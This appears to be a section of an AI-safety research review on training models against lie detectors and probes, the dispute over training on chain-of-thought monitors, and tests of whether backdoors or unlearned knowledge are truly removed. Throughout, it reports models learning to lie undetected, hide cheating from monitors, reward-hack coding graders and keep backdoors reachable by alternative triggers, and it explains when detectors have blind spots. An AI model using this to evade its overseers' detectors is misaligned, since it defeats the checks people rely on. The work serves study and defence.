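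### Detector-assisted preference training

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) examines when training with a lie detector makes a model honest and when it teaches the model to evade the detector. In its setup, a developer has two kinds of human rater. Inexpensive raters prefer a lie to the truth unless something alerts them to it, while expensive raters recognize lies and reject them. The developer pays for a few expensive labels, trains a detector on them, and then sends only flagged responses to the expensive raters.

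A lie detector lets a developer catch many more lies with the same number of expensive labels. Suppose 10% of 120,000 responses are lies, and a detector trained on 300 lies catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of truthful responses. Finding the 300 lies takes about 3,000 labels, and checking the flagged responses takes another 15,000. Labeling 18,000 random responses would catch only 15% of the lies.

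For the experiment, Cundy and Gleave had commercial language models write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each contains a prompt with several pieces of background information, a question, and two responses, one truthful and one deceptive. A response counts as deceptive if it directly contradicts information in the prompt. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual happened recently.

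1. Train a detector on 5% of the examples. It is a linear probe that reads the residual stream at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at the last token of the response.
2. Run the detector on another 90% of the examples, and assign a reward of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie.
3. Use these rewards to simulate which response in each pair a rater would prefer.
4. Fine-tune the Llama model on the preferred responses, then train it further with DPO or with reinforcement learning.
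5. Test the result on prompts from the remaining 5%, with GPT-4o judging which responses are lies. Its verdicts matched human labels 91% of the time.

Step 3 uses a standard formula for noisy preferences. If R is the reward for the truth and R′ the reward for the lie, the simulated rater prefers the lie with probability:

1/(1 + e^(R − R′))

This is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, for an undetected lie and 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%, for a detected one. The paper gives 5% for a detected lie, but that would require a reward gap of 3 instead of 2.

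DPO trains on the stored pairs. The alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write its own responses, eight per prompt in this experiment. A reward model trained on the preference labels scores them, and the update makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose six of the eight are truthful, one is a detected lie and one is an undetected lie, and the reward model scores them as intended, giving 1 to each truthful response, −1 to the detected lie and 2 to the undetected lie. The average is 7/8, so each truthful response is 0.125 above it and the undetected lie is 1.125 above it. The undetected lie is therefore reinforced more than the six truthful responses combined, which total 0.75 above the average.

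The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts. The detection rate is the share of lies that the detector caught when the researchers labeled the data.

| Training method | Detection rate | Responses that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the trained models switched abruptly from honest to dishonest as the detection rate fell. Below about 70% to 75%, they lied in more than 85% of their responses. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. The Llama model lied in about 22% of its responses before this training, often because the prompt said that someone was forcing it to lie. DPO therefore succeeded mainly in not teaching the model to exploit labels that often rewarded lying.

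Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. A model trained with GRPO tries several answers to the same question and learns which wording scores best. DPO provides only one fixed pair per question, so it's hard for the model to learn what separates lies the detector misses from lies it catches. The model can still learn how often the labels favor lies. At a detection rate of 82%, they favor the lie in about 23% of pairs by the formula, or 17% if the paper's figure of 5% is right. The DPO model lied 15% of the time.

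The experiment has two limitations. The detector always read the original model's activations, even when scoring a trained model's responses, so the trained model could get past it only by changing what it wrote, not by changing how it represented a lie internally. The lies in the test came from the same dataset as those in training, so the experiment did not test whether honesty would extend to another kind of lie.

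### When lying pays

If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average reward for lying is:

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth gets a reward of 1, so it gets a higher reward than lying whenever the detection rate t is above 1/3. The model trained with a detection rate of 57% still lied 93% of the time, even though by this calculation lying would get an average reward of only 0.29.

The calculation assumes that the detector misses lies at random, so every lie is equally likely to get through. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of lie, and the detector always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth. The detection rate is 90%, and a model that mixed all ten kinds would earn an average reward of 2 − 2.7 = −0.7. A model that told only the tenth kind would earn 2 every time. Whether a model can gain by lying therefore depends on the detection rate for the kind of lie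 the detector catches least often, and the overall rate can be much higher than that.

The KL penalty limits how far a model can go toward such a lie. GRPO maximizes the reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model, which here is the model after fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If the reference model gives a response y the probability π₀(y), the best possible policy under this objective gives it a probability proportional to:

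π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β)

An undetected lie receives a reward 1 higher than the truth, so training can multiply the lie's odds relative to the truth by e^(1/β). This factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, the default in these experiments, so a kind of undetected lie that the reference model tells once in 22,000 responses could become roughly as common as the truth. The factor is about 485 million at β = 0.05 and 7.4 at β = 0.5.

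The experiments agree with the direction of this calculation. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell toward zero as β increased. Below β = 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies, and at the lowest values of β they followed a single repetitive template. The formula gives an upper limit, because training can reinforce a lie only after the model produces it. A lie that occurs once in 22,000 responses would appear about seven times in a run of 150,000.

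For training to teach a model to evade the detector, the reward model also has to learn which lies escape detection. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, so few went undetected that the reward model had trouble recognizing them. This seems to be why training produced honest models even though the assigned rewards still favored undetected lies. With a stronger reward model that learned directly from the assigned rewards, Cundy and Gleave needed a more accurate detector before GRPO produced honest models. A detector that works with a small reward model may therefore not be accurate enough for a stronger one.

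It is unclear how this will change with larger models. Training runs on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend. Detectors get better with size, but larger reward models probably need fewer examples to learn what the detector misses. The researchers also question whether strong KL penalties are practical for the most capable models, since developers of reasoning models now use low values of β.

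A cheaper variant penalizes every flagged response instead of sending it to an expensive rater. With 60,000 lies, an 80% detection rate and 1% false alarms, this would save 48,600 of the rater's labels. Preliminary results were similar to those of the main method at detection rates of 80% to 90%, but deception rose again above 90%. Detection rates that high came with many more false alarms, and the penalties on truthful responses gave the reward model extra information about what the detector reacts to.

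### Probe penalties on sycophancy and toxicity

Experiments on other traits show that how a probe is used in training also matters. In *Linear probe penalties reduce LLM sycophancy* (2024), Papadatos and Freedman used a probe for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to Cundy and Gleave, Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by adding the probe to best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-N puts limited pressure on a probe because it can only choose among responses that the model already gives. With N = 16, a response that occurs once in 22,000 samples would be available for about one prompt in 1,400.

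Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested two ways of using a probe to fine-tune Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. They chose toxicity because a text classifier can recognize it, giving them an independent measure of success. In the first method, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They then used DPO to train it to prefer the response with the lowest probe score over the one with the highest. For comparison, they made another set of pairs using a text classifier's scores.

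The researchers also checked how well probes could still detect toxicity afterward, using AUROC, another name for the ROC-AUC score in the backdoor experiments. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers trained the held-out probes beforehand but did not use them to choose responses.

| Source of preferences | Toxic responses | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes trained afterward |
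|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23% | – | – |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Average of ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training on the probe's preferences reduced toxicity and left it easy to detect. Surprisingly, training on the text classifier damaged the probes more, although that training never used them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to distinguish responses by their probe scores pushes the model to keep the features that the probes use. These results are preliminary. Each figure comes from a single training run, and with 100 test prompts, the difference between 11% and 14% is three responses.

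The second method added the probe's output directly to the loss while the model learned to imitate toxic comments:

Loss = L + λp(h)

L is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, p(h) is the probability of toxicity that the probe calculates from the activations h, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of toxic responses from 22% to 38%, and the penalty reduced the final rate only to 35%. The probes used in the penalty had a slightly lower AUROC than after ordinary fine-tuning (0.942–0.958, compared with 0.974), but new probes still worked well.

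The two methods differ in whether gradients pass through the probe. In DPO, the probe only ranks finished text, so no gradient passes through it. In the second method, the penalty's gradient with respect to the activations is λp(1 − p)w, where w is the probe's direction. Training can lower the penalty by shifting the activations slightly against w, whether or not the text becomes less toxic. Circuit breakers also send gradients into the activations, but their loss falls only when the whole activation vector turns away from its original direction. The fine-tuning data in the second method also rewarded toxic text in every batch, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient.

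### Lies of a kind the detector has not seen

The incentive to tell lies that a detector always misses matters most if detectors have large blind spots. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., August 2026), a study from a fellowship program at Anthropic, presents evidence that some do. The researchers built 12 settings in which language models lie without being trained to lie for the experiment. In some, models contradicted facts they had stated correctly when asked neutrally. In others, they agreed with a user's mistake, denied having an ability, or gave a false account of how they had reached an answer.

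They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to read a transcript of their own behavior and answer whether they had lied. They trained on about 5,000 examples covering half the types of lie, and tested on both halves. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

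Detectors worked mainly in settings that superficially resembled the ones they were trained on. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw ASCII art also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly. One trained on factual lies did not work on role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lies almost never flagged deliberate underperformance.

In training, a detector's detection rate at a tolerable false-alarm rate is more informative than its AUROC. If the scores for lies and truthful answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about 50% of lies while flagging 1% of truthful answers. With an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75, it would catch only 6% to 9% of lies at the same false-alarm rate. Even with 10% false alarms, it would catch about 30% to 37%, which is close to the break-even rate of one third in the calculation above. The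 bell-curve assumption is rough, but it predicts that Cundy and Gleave's detector would catch 87% of lies at 1% false alarms, compared with about 91% measured.

These results do not directly show that a penalty based on an activation probe would fail. Hopkins and colleagues trained models to report on themselves in text, and they state that their negative result is specific to this kind of fine-tuning. One of their explanations is that a model may not have access to the cause of its answer. For instance, if a star next to an answer option influences the model's choice, the model may make up a plausible reason without concealing anything. A probe might avoid this problem because it can detect information that the model cannot report.

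Their other explanations would apply to probes too. A model playing a company spokesperson may represent different things as true while in that role. If so, the label "lie" is wrong, and any detector trained on it learns to recognize role-play. Some agreement with users may be a reflex rather than an attempt to mislead. The labels were unreliable. About a quarter of them changed when the researchers had GPT-5 review the transcripts, and 46% changed for one type of sycophancy.

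Activation probes have shown a similar weakness in separate tests. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-9B with factual statements under honest and dishonest system prompts, then tested them on ten deception datasets. Zou and colleagues had found their honesty direction in a similar way. When Natarajan, Jain and colleagues instead trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

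| Probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and dishonest prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after testing | 0.797 |

The last row is an upper limit, because a developer can't choose a probe by looking at the test results. The wording of the system prompts explained about 71% of the differences between probes, far more than the layer or the factual statements did. On MASK questions about facts the model knew, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe built from prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kinds of deception concern them most and build a probe for each.

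In training, this advice may still miss some kinds of lie. A developer can build probes for the kinds on a list and penalize all of them, but the probes may flag an unlisted kind only about as often as they flag honest statements. If such a lie also earns more reward than the truth, training will reinforce it whenever it comes up. Neither experiment shows how often this would happen, because Hopkins and colleagues did not use their detectors to train for honesty, and Cundy and Gleave tested only one dataset.

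A larger model that reads the transcript might have fewer blind spots. In tests by Hopkins and colleagues, Qwen3-235B detected lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, using simple instructions and no fine-tuning. Detection generally improved with model size and was better when the question was about "the AI in this conversation" instead of "you". But a monitor that reads only text depends on the transcript containing enough evidence of the lie. These results also cover only controlled settings so far.

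### The dispute over training on internal signals

Some researchers think developers should not train on detectors like these. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process behind it or on the tools they use to inspect that process. Developers need those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving. If training rewards the model for satisfying the tools, he argues, it will learn to defeat them, and developers will no longer be able to rely on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2022, writing that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

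Much of the evidence for this position comes from the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI penalized a model when its chain of thought showed that it was cheating on coding tasks. The model learned to cheat without making this obvious in its reasoning. Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues report in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* that a model trained against a chain-of-thought monitor can also hide dangerous reasoning on tasks outside its training. Other experiments have shown that monitors that read activations can be fooled too.

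Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts this argument for current language models. He thinks training them on an internal detector in the straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless the detector becomes good enough to catch every bad thought. He defends a different design, based on how he thinks the human brain works. People feel rewarded when they merely believe that a distant friend is happy, so the brain's reward system must be able to respond to beliefs, which are internal states.

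Byrnes thinks people can't easily cheat this system because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately. In a simplified version of his model, b is a vector that represents a plan, and w·b is the value the system assigns to that plan. A detector reads b and affects the reward, but the reward changes only w, while prediction errors change b. A penalty for deceptive plans therefore lowers their value without creating a gradient that disguises them.

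About a week after publishing the post, Byrnes added a correction. If the system already has a plan for deceiving people that doesn't set off the detector, and happens to try it, the reward will make it more likely to do so again. The separation only stops training from directly creating such a plan. Transformers also have no separate sets of weights for beliefs and desires. One commenter suggested letting the reward update only the weights responsible for desires, but acknowledged that such weights may not exist.

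*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a reply from March 2026 by a writer who goes by williawa, argues that even in ordinary language models, some ways of using a probe do much less damage than others. It ranks four setups from most to least risky:

- sending gradients through the probe;
- using the probe's score only as a reward;
- using it as a reward, but reading the activations of a frozen copy of the model;
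- separating beliefs from desires, as Byrnes proposes.

The case for the second setup depends on honest responses being much more common than undetected cheating. Suppose a model cheats in 16 of 32 attempts at a task, and an accurate probe flags nearly all of the 16. Almost every unflagged attempt is then honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty and only rarely a failure of the probe. This describes the first few updates well, but if an undetected lie earns more reward than the truth, as it did in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, its share of responses grows with every update, however small it was at the start. The argument is stronger when honest behavior earns as much reward as undetected cheating, because the reward then doesn't favor the probe's rare failures.

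Results on coding tasks are mostly consistent with that. In one experiment, models solved programming problems with access to the function that graded their solutions. Using a probe's score as a penalty eliminated cheating in every run, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. A minority of runs showed signs that the model was evading the probe. In separate experiments on four models, combining strong probe and KL penalties led to honest solutions, and the models passed as many tests as models that had no reason to cheat.

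*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, from April 2026, questions whether internal signals deserve a special rule, since human ratings and reward model scores are also imperfect stand-ins for good behavior and developers routinely train on those. The post quotes interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that some goals may be easier to specify through a model's internals, which might show, for example, whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. On this view, developers should decide which measures to train on and which to keep for evaluation. Critics of training on internals reply that developers will gradually train on all their measures to fix everyday flaws and have none left to reveal a serious problem.

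A developer can also use a detector only for screening, by training models without it and discarding any that it catches. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* proposed a simple way to compare this with using the detector as a training signal. Suppose a training process produces an aligned model 60% of the time, a misaligned model that the detector catches 30% of the time, and a misaligned model that it misses 10% of the time. If the developer keeps discarding and retraining until a model passes, the probability that it is misaligned is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%.

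Training on the detector instead would make some of the models it catches aligned and teach others to evade it. If e is the share that becomes undetectable, the final probability of misalignment is 0.1 + 0.3e. In this example, that is lower than the 14% left by screening only if e is below about one in seven. Screening takes more training runs, but it doesn't make the detector less reliable.

The rule against training on internals also assumes that a monitor stays reliable if developers leave it out of training, but it often doesn't. In some coding experiments discussed in replies up to July 2026, models learned through ordinary reinforcement learning, without any probe penalty, to cheat by writing the expected answers into their code. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, though a new probe trained on examples from the same task still detected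 the cheating perfectly. The models had also become more likely to say that such cheating was acceptable, so they may no longer have represented it as deceptive. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that written reasoning can also become less revealing, even when the training signal depends only on the final output.

These findings weaken the case for an absolute ban, but they do not show that training on a probe is safe. If ordinary training has already made a monitor less reliable, training against it could make it worse. The July discussion settled on a narrower rule, that developers may train on some measures of good behavior as long as they keep others that don't share the same weaknesses. It is still unclear how much the weaknesses of different monitors overlap.

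### What developers say they do

Public statements from AI developers mostly concern the chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents large AI developers, calls monitoring of this text one layer of protection among several in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), and warns that future development choices could easily destroy it. The forum recommends that, all else equal, developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", but this does not commit them to doing so.

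Developers have found even this rule hard to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases involving Claude models, drawing partly on Anthropic's own disclosures. A technical error that went unnoticed for a long time let the training signal for several models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, depend on their chains of thought. An earlier error had the same effect on Opus 4.6, but in far fewer training episodes. The training signal for Opus 4 also depended on its chains of thought, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

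Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, openly trains models on their internal signals. It uses probes to find claims that a model may have made up, prompts the model to correct or withdraw them, and rewards the model according to other probes that grade the corrections. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the model. Goodfire reports that the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate when run with the probes, and that the probes still worked after training. Goodfire has since reproduced the method on a training platform that customers can use in a private test. A limited search found no statement from a large developer on whether it trains its released models against activation probes for lying.

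## Testing whether a behavior was removed or only suppressed

A model that stops showing a behavior in tests may have lost it, or may still show it in situations the tests did not cover. The difference matters if someone can bring the behavior back with a new jailbreak, further fine-tuning or the real trigger. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a strict definition of removal for facts. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Training has removed this fact if the final weights would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the true answer been 1949. Nobody can check this directly on a large model, and a behavior such as lying has no alternative answer to swap in. In practice, the evidence for removal comes from trying hard to bring the behavior back and failing.

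### A test procedure

1. Before training, set aside the triggers, attacks or kinds of lie for the final test. Use a separate group to choose the layer, perturbation bound and checkpoint.
2. From the same starting model, train one comparison model with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and another with random perturbations as large as the attack's. Give each the same number of weight updates and the same amount of tuning.
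3. Measure how often each model shows the behavior, how capable it is, and how often it refuses harmless requests.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report every run.
5. Try to bring the behavior back by fine-tuning the model, searching for other triggers and editing its activations. Make the same attempts on a model that never had the behavior.

The final test should use whole categories that were held out of training. Lie detectors often fail on kinds of lie missing from their training data, and a model trained against lying could have the same weakness. For jailbreaks, a developer could hold out every attack that prefills the answer instead of a few examples of each attack. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran 11 attacks on 65 models and found that three underlying patterns explained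 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked. A new type of attack is therefore more likely to expose a new weakness than another attack of a familiar type.

The comparison models show which part of the method reduced the behavior. Suppose a backdoor works 95% of the time before training, 40% after ordinary fine-tuning, 25% after training with random perturbations and 20% after LAT. The success rate is 75 points lower after LAT, but only 5 of those points come from searching for the worst perturbation. Random perturbations of equal size still push much less in any particular direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 6 typically has a component of only about 0.09 along a given direction, whereas an attack can use the full length of 6 in that direction.

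Scores on ordinary prompts can improve while a backdoor gets stronger. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the CalatheaOrnata model with DPO alone, its safety score without the trigger rose from 2.64 to 3.56, but the training also strengthened the backdoor. To measure over-refusal, they had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, which helps detect a model that has learned to refuse a writing style. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a vague, useless answer would have counted as compliance. Reading a sample of the answers would catch this.

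### What zero failures can show

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering it to one in a million requires about 3 million such trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. These figures also assume that the grader detects every failure. If it misses one in five, the bound after 300 trials with no detected failures is about 1.2%.

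Trials are often less independent than they look. Ten responses to each of 30 prompts make 300 responses, but if the model always behaves the same way on a given prompt, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is 9.5%. The same applies to triggers and training runs. If training suppresses all eight held-out triggers, more than 30% of similar triggers could still work, however many prompts the developer tried with each one. A method that fails 45% of the time could still succeed in all five training runs.

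Even a very large test covers only the distribution it draws from. Suppose one deployment prompt in 10 million contains a trigger, and the trigger always makes the model misbehave. Three million prompts from this distribution have a 74% chance of containing no trigger. The resulting bound of one failure per million would be correct, since the true rate is one in 10 million, but anyone who knows the trigger could still make the model fail every time. The bound also stops applying if users start writing different prompts or attackers invent a new jailbreak.

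The procedure therefore includes attempts to bring the behavior back. Fine-tuning can reveal weaknesses that a search over prompts would miss. Che and colleagues compared the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of five prompt-based attacks on each of 65 models, and fine-tuning worked at least as well on 64. It also worked at least as well on 60 of the models when compared with private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the researchers could not see. A developer can therefore use the results of fine-tuning attacks as a fairly cautious estimate of what an unfamiliar prompt might achieve, though not as a guaranteed upper limit.

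### Relearning from two examples

The most direct tests of removal come from experiments on unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget particular knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make Zephyr-7B forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. They measured what remained with the multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

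One of their methods was representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It chooses a random vector v and trains the model so that its activations at one layer move toward v on text about the unwanted subject, while its activations on other text stay the same. If h is the activation of the model in training and h₀ is that of the original model, the two losses are:

Forget: ‖h − v‖²

Retain: ‖h − h₀‖²

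Later layers then receive roughly the same meaningless vector for any text about the unwanted subject. The version with LAT also perturbed the activations just before that layer to make the model better at predicting the unwanted text, then trained the model so that RMU worked despite the perturbation. The other unlearning method, gradient ascent, directly trained the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability.

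To test relearning, the researchers trained the unlearned model for 20 steps on two documents from the text it was meant to forget. They tested it after 5, 10 and 20 steps and kept the highest score. On average, this retraining closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when the unlearning did not use LAT, and 59.9% when it did.

The table shows two of the comparisons in more detail. The last two columns are calculated from the average scores.

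| Method and subject | Original | After unlearning | After relearning | Points regained | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 102% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 80% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 | 45% |
| RMU with LAT, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 | 35% |

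In both comparisons, the models trained with LAT regained at least as many points as the others. They closed a smaller share of the gap because unlearning had left them with lower scores, and they also ended with lower scores. Lower final scores are useful to a developer, but they don't show that LAT made the knowledge harder to relearn.

The differences between methods are also uncertain, because each figure is an average over only three training runs. For RMU on biology, relearning brought the score to 50.3% without LAT and 43.0% with it. The standard errors were 5.8 and 7.4 points, so the 7.3-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 9.4 points. Still, scores after relearning were lower with LAT in all four combinations of method and subject.

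LAT's advantage did not reappear when Che and colleagues tested RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model scored 70% on the biology questions. RMU reduced this to 26%, and the most effective attack on the model's weights or activations raised it to 57%. RMU with LAT reduced the score to 32%, and the most effective attack raised it to 64%. The attacks recovered about 70% of the lost score without LAT and 84% with it. These figures come from one selected checkpoint per method, so they don't establish that LAT makes unlearning worse.

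They also tested circuit breakers as an unlearning method. The model kept most of its general ability, but its score on the biology questions rose from 26% to 66% after the strongest attack. Only one method, TAR, kept the score low, at 36%, but the resulting model struggled to write fluently. None of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 steps. *Erase or Hide?*, also from 2025, found that even harmless retraining restored some of the target knowledge in most of the unlearned models it tested. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still describes the reasons for this weakness as poorly understood.

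### What recovery does and does not show

Two documents are unlikely to contain the answers to hundreds of questions about a subject. If training on them restores most of a model's score, much of the missing knowledge was probably still in the weights. If training restores 60% of the lost score, the knowledge behind the other 40% may still be there too, since more examples, other training settings or a different attack might recover it. Training on the two documents may also have taught the model something new.

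Deeb and Roger designed a test to separate hidden knowledge from new learning. They take a set of unrelated facts that a developer wants removed and split it into two groups, T and V. After unlearning both, they retrain the model on T and test it on V. Learning when one historical event happened should not reveal the year of another, so a recovery on V suggests that the model still had those facts. They measure it as follows:

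Recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining)

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, when unlearning reduced performance on other subjects by no more than 5%. This is not directly comparable with the 74.7% above, because guessing also contributes to the score. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a model that had forgotten everything would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of about 42%.

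The results were different for randomly generated birthdays that the models had learned through fine-tuning, where two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so those two methods seem to have left little of the information in place. The backdoors described earlier also came from fine-tuning, so they may be easier to remove than behavior learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of this kind.

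Retraining can also fail to recover knowledge that the model still has. If a model hid each fact separately, in a different part of the network, retraining on the facts in T might not recover those in V. Deeb and Roger tested a milder case by training a model to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Unlearning reduced its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised its accuracy on the rest to 83%.

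A developer could adapt this test to backdoors by planting several with unrelated triggers and responses, applying the removal method to all of them, and then retraining the model to reinstall half. If the other half come back too, the method had only suppressed them. The developer should also retrain a clean model in the same way, in case learning some backdoors makes a model more likely to respond to any odd phrase.

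This control matters because recovery tests can teach a model more than experimenters expect. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small model Phi-1.5 on questions about invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about other invented authors also rose substantially. Phi-1.5 came out before the dataset existed, so it could not have learned those answers in its original training. The questions must have contained patterns that helped it guess.

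An optimized prompt can carry information too. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can encode about 1,500 bits. Specifying the right answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so a string of that length could in principle contain those answers. Feng and colleagues showed that some transfer is possible. They trained a small Llama model until it had memorized the answers to a test, then used that model to optimize a prefix. Adding the prefix to the original model's questions raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The search had an unusually good source of answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much information ordinary attacks carry.

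Comparing the model with one that never had the knowledge or behavior helps with both problems. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model retrained without the Harry Potter books for this comparison. A model using the paper's own method relearned the books at about the same rate as the retrained model, which is good evidence of removal, but fine-tuning reversed a standard unlearning method within 10 steps. Retraining a large model from scratch costs too much for most developers, but those who plant a backdoor themselves can keep a copy of the model from before they added it.

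### Other triggers for the same backdoor

Removing a known trigger may leave a backdoor that other inputs can still set off. In March 2026, Abad, Franch and colleagues tested this in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, using image classifiers that assigned a fixed wrong label when the trigger was present. The triggers included a small white square, a faint overlaid picture and a slight warping of the image.

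The researchers estimated a backdoor direction much as NEEDLE does, then searched for small changes to each image that moved the activations in that direction and produced the same wrong label. They call these changes alternative triggers.

On a set of images with ten classes, two repair methods reduced the original triggers' success rates to between 8% and 21%, where chance would give 10%. Alternative triggers still succeeded 63% to 87% of the time on the repaired models. Fine-tuning on correctly labeled images that contained the known trigger also made most of the original triggers ineffective, but alternative triggers often still worked.

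The guided search results from Abad and colleagues are good evidence that testing only the known trigger can make a model look safer than it is. They are weaker evidence that the original backdoor survived, because small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool ordinary classifiers too. An attack optimized only to produce the target label, without using the backdoor direction, succeeded over 96% of the time on some of the backdoored models before any repair. Abad and colleagues did not run their guided search on models that had never had a backdoor, so we can't tell from the results whether it exploited remains of the backdoor or this general weakness. They also optimized a separate change for each image, whereas most attackers would want one trigger that works on every image.

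The experiments do not directly show what would happen in a language model, whose inputs are discrete tokens. The concern is still reasonable there, because adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* found other prompts that set off the bad behavior, and the backdoors that Kim and colleagues studied depended largely on one direction at each layer. An experimenter could look for prompts that move a repaired model's activations along such a direction and test the same prompts on a clean model.

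### How LAT changes the representation of refusal

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesized that LAT removes the parts of a network responsible for harmful behavior. They thought their results supported this hypothesis but did not confirm it. An analysis of refusal gives some evidence against it, at least for one form of LAT.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with perturbations to the token embeddings, and one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They ran 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions through each version and recorded the difference in activations for each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in those differences.

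LAT made refusal more concentrated, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over more directions. The first direction accounted for about 54% of the variation in the LAT model, and the first two for about 74%. In the original model, the figures were 49% and 54%, and in the model with embedding perturbations they were 44% and 49%.

Next, they calculated each version's refusal direction at layer 14, removed one of these directions from the activations throughout the network, and gave each model 520 harmful requests. The table shows how often the models still refused.

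| Model | Its own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

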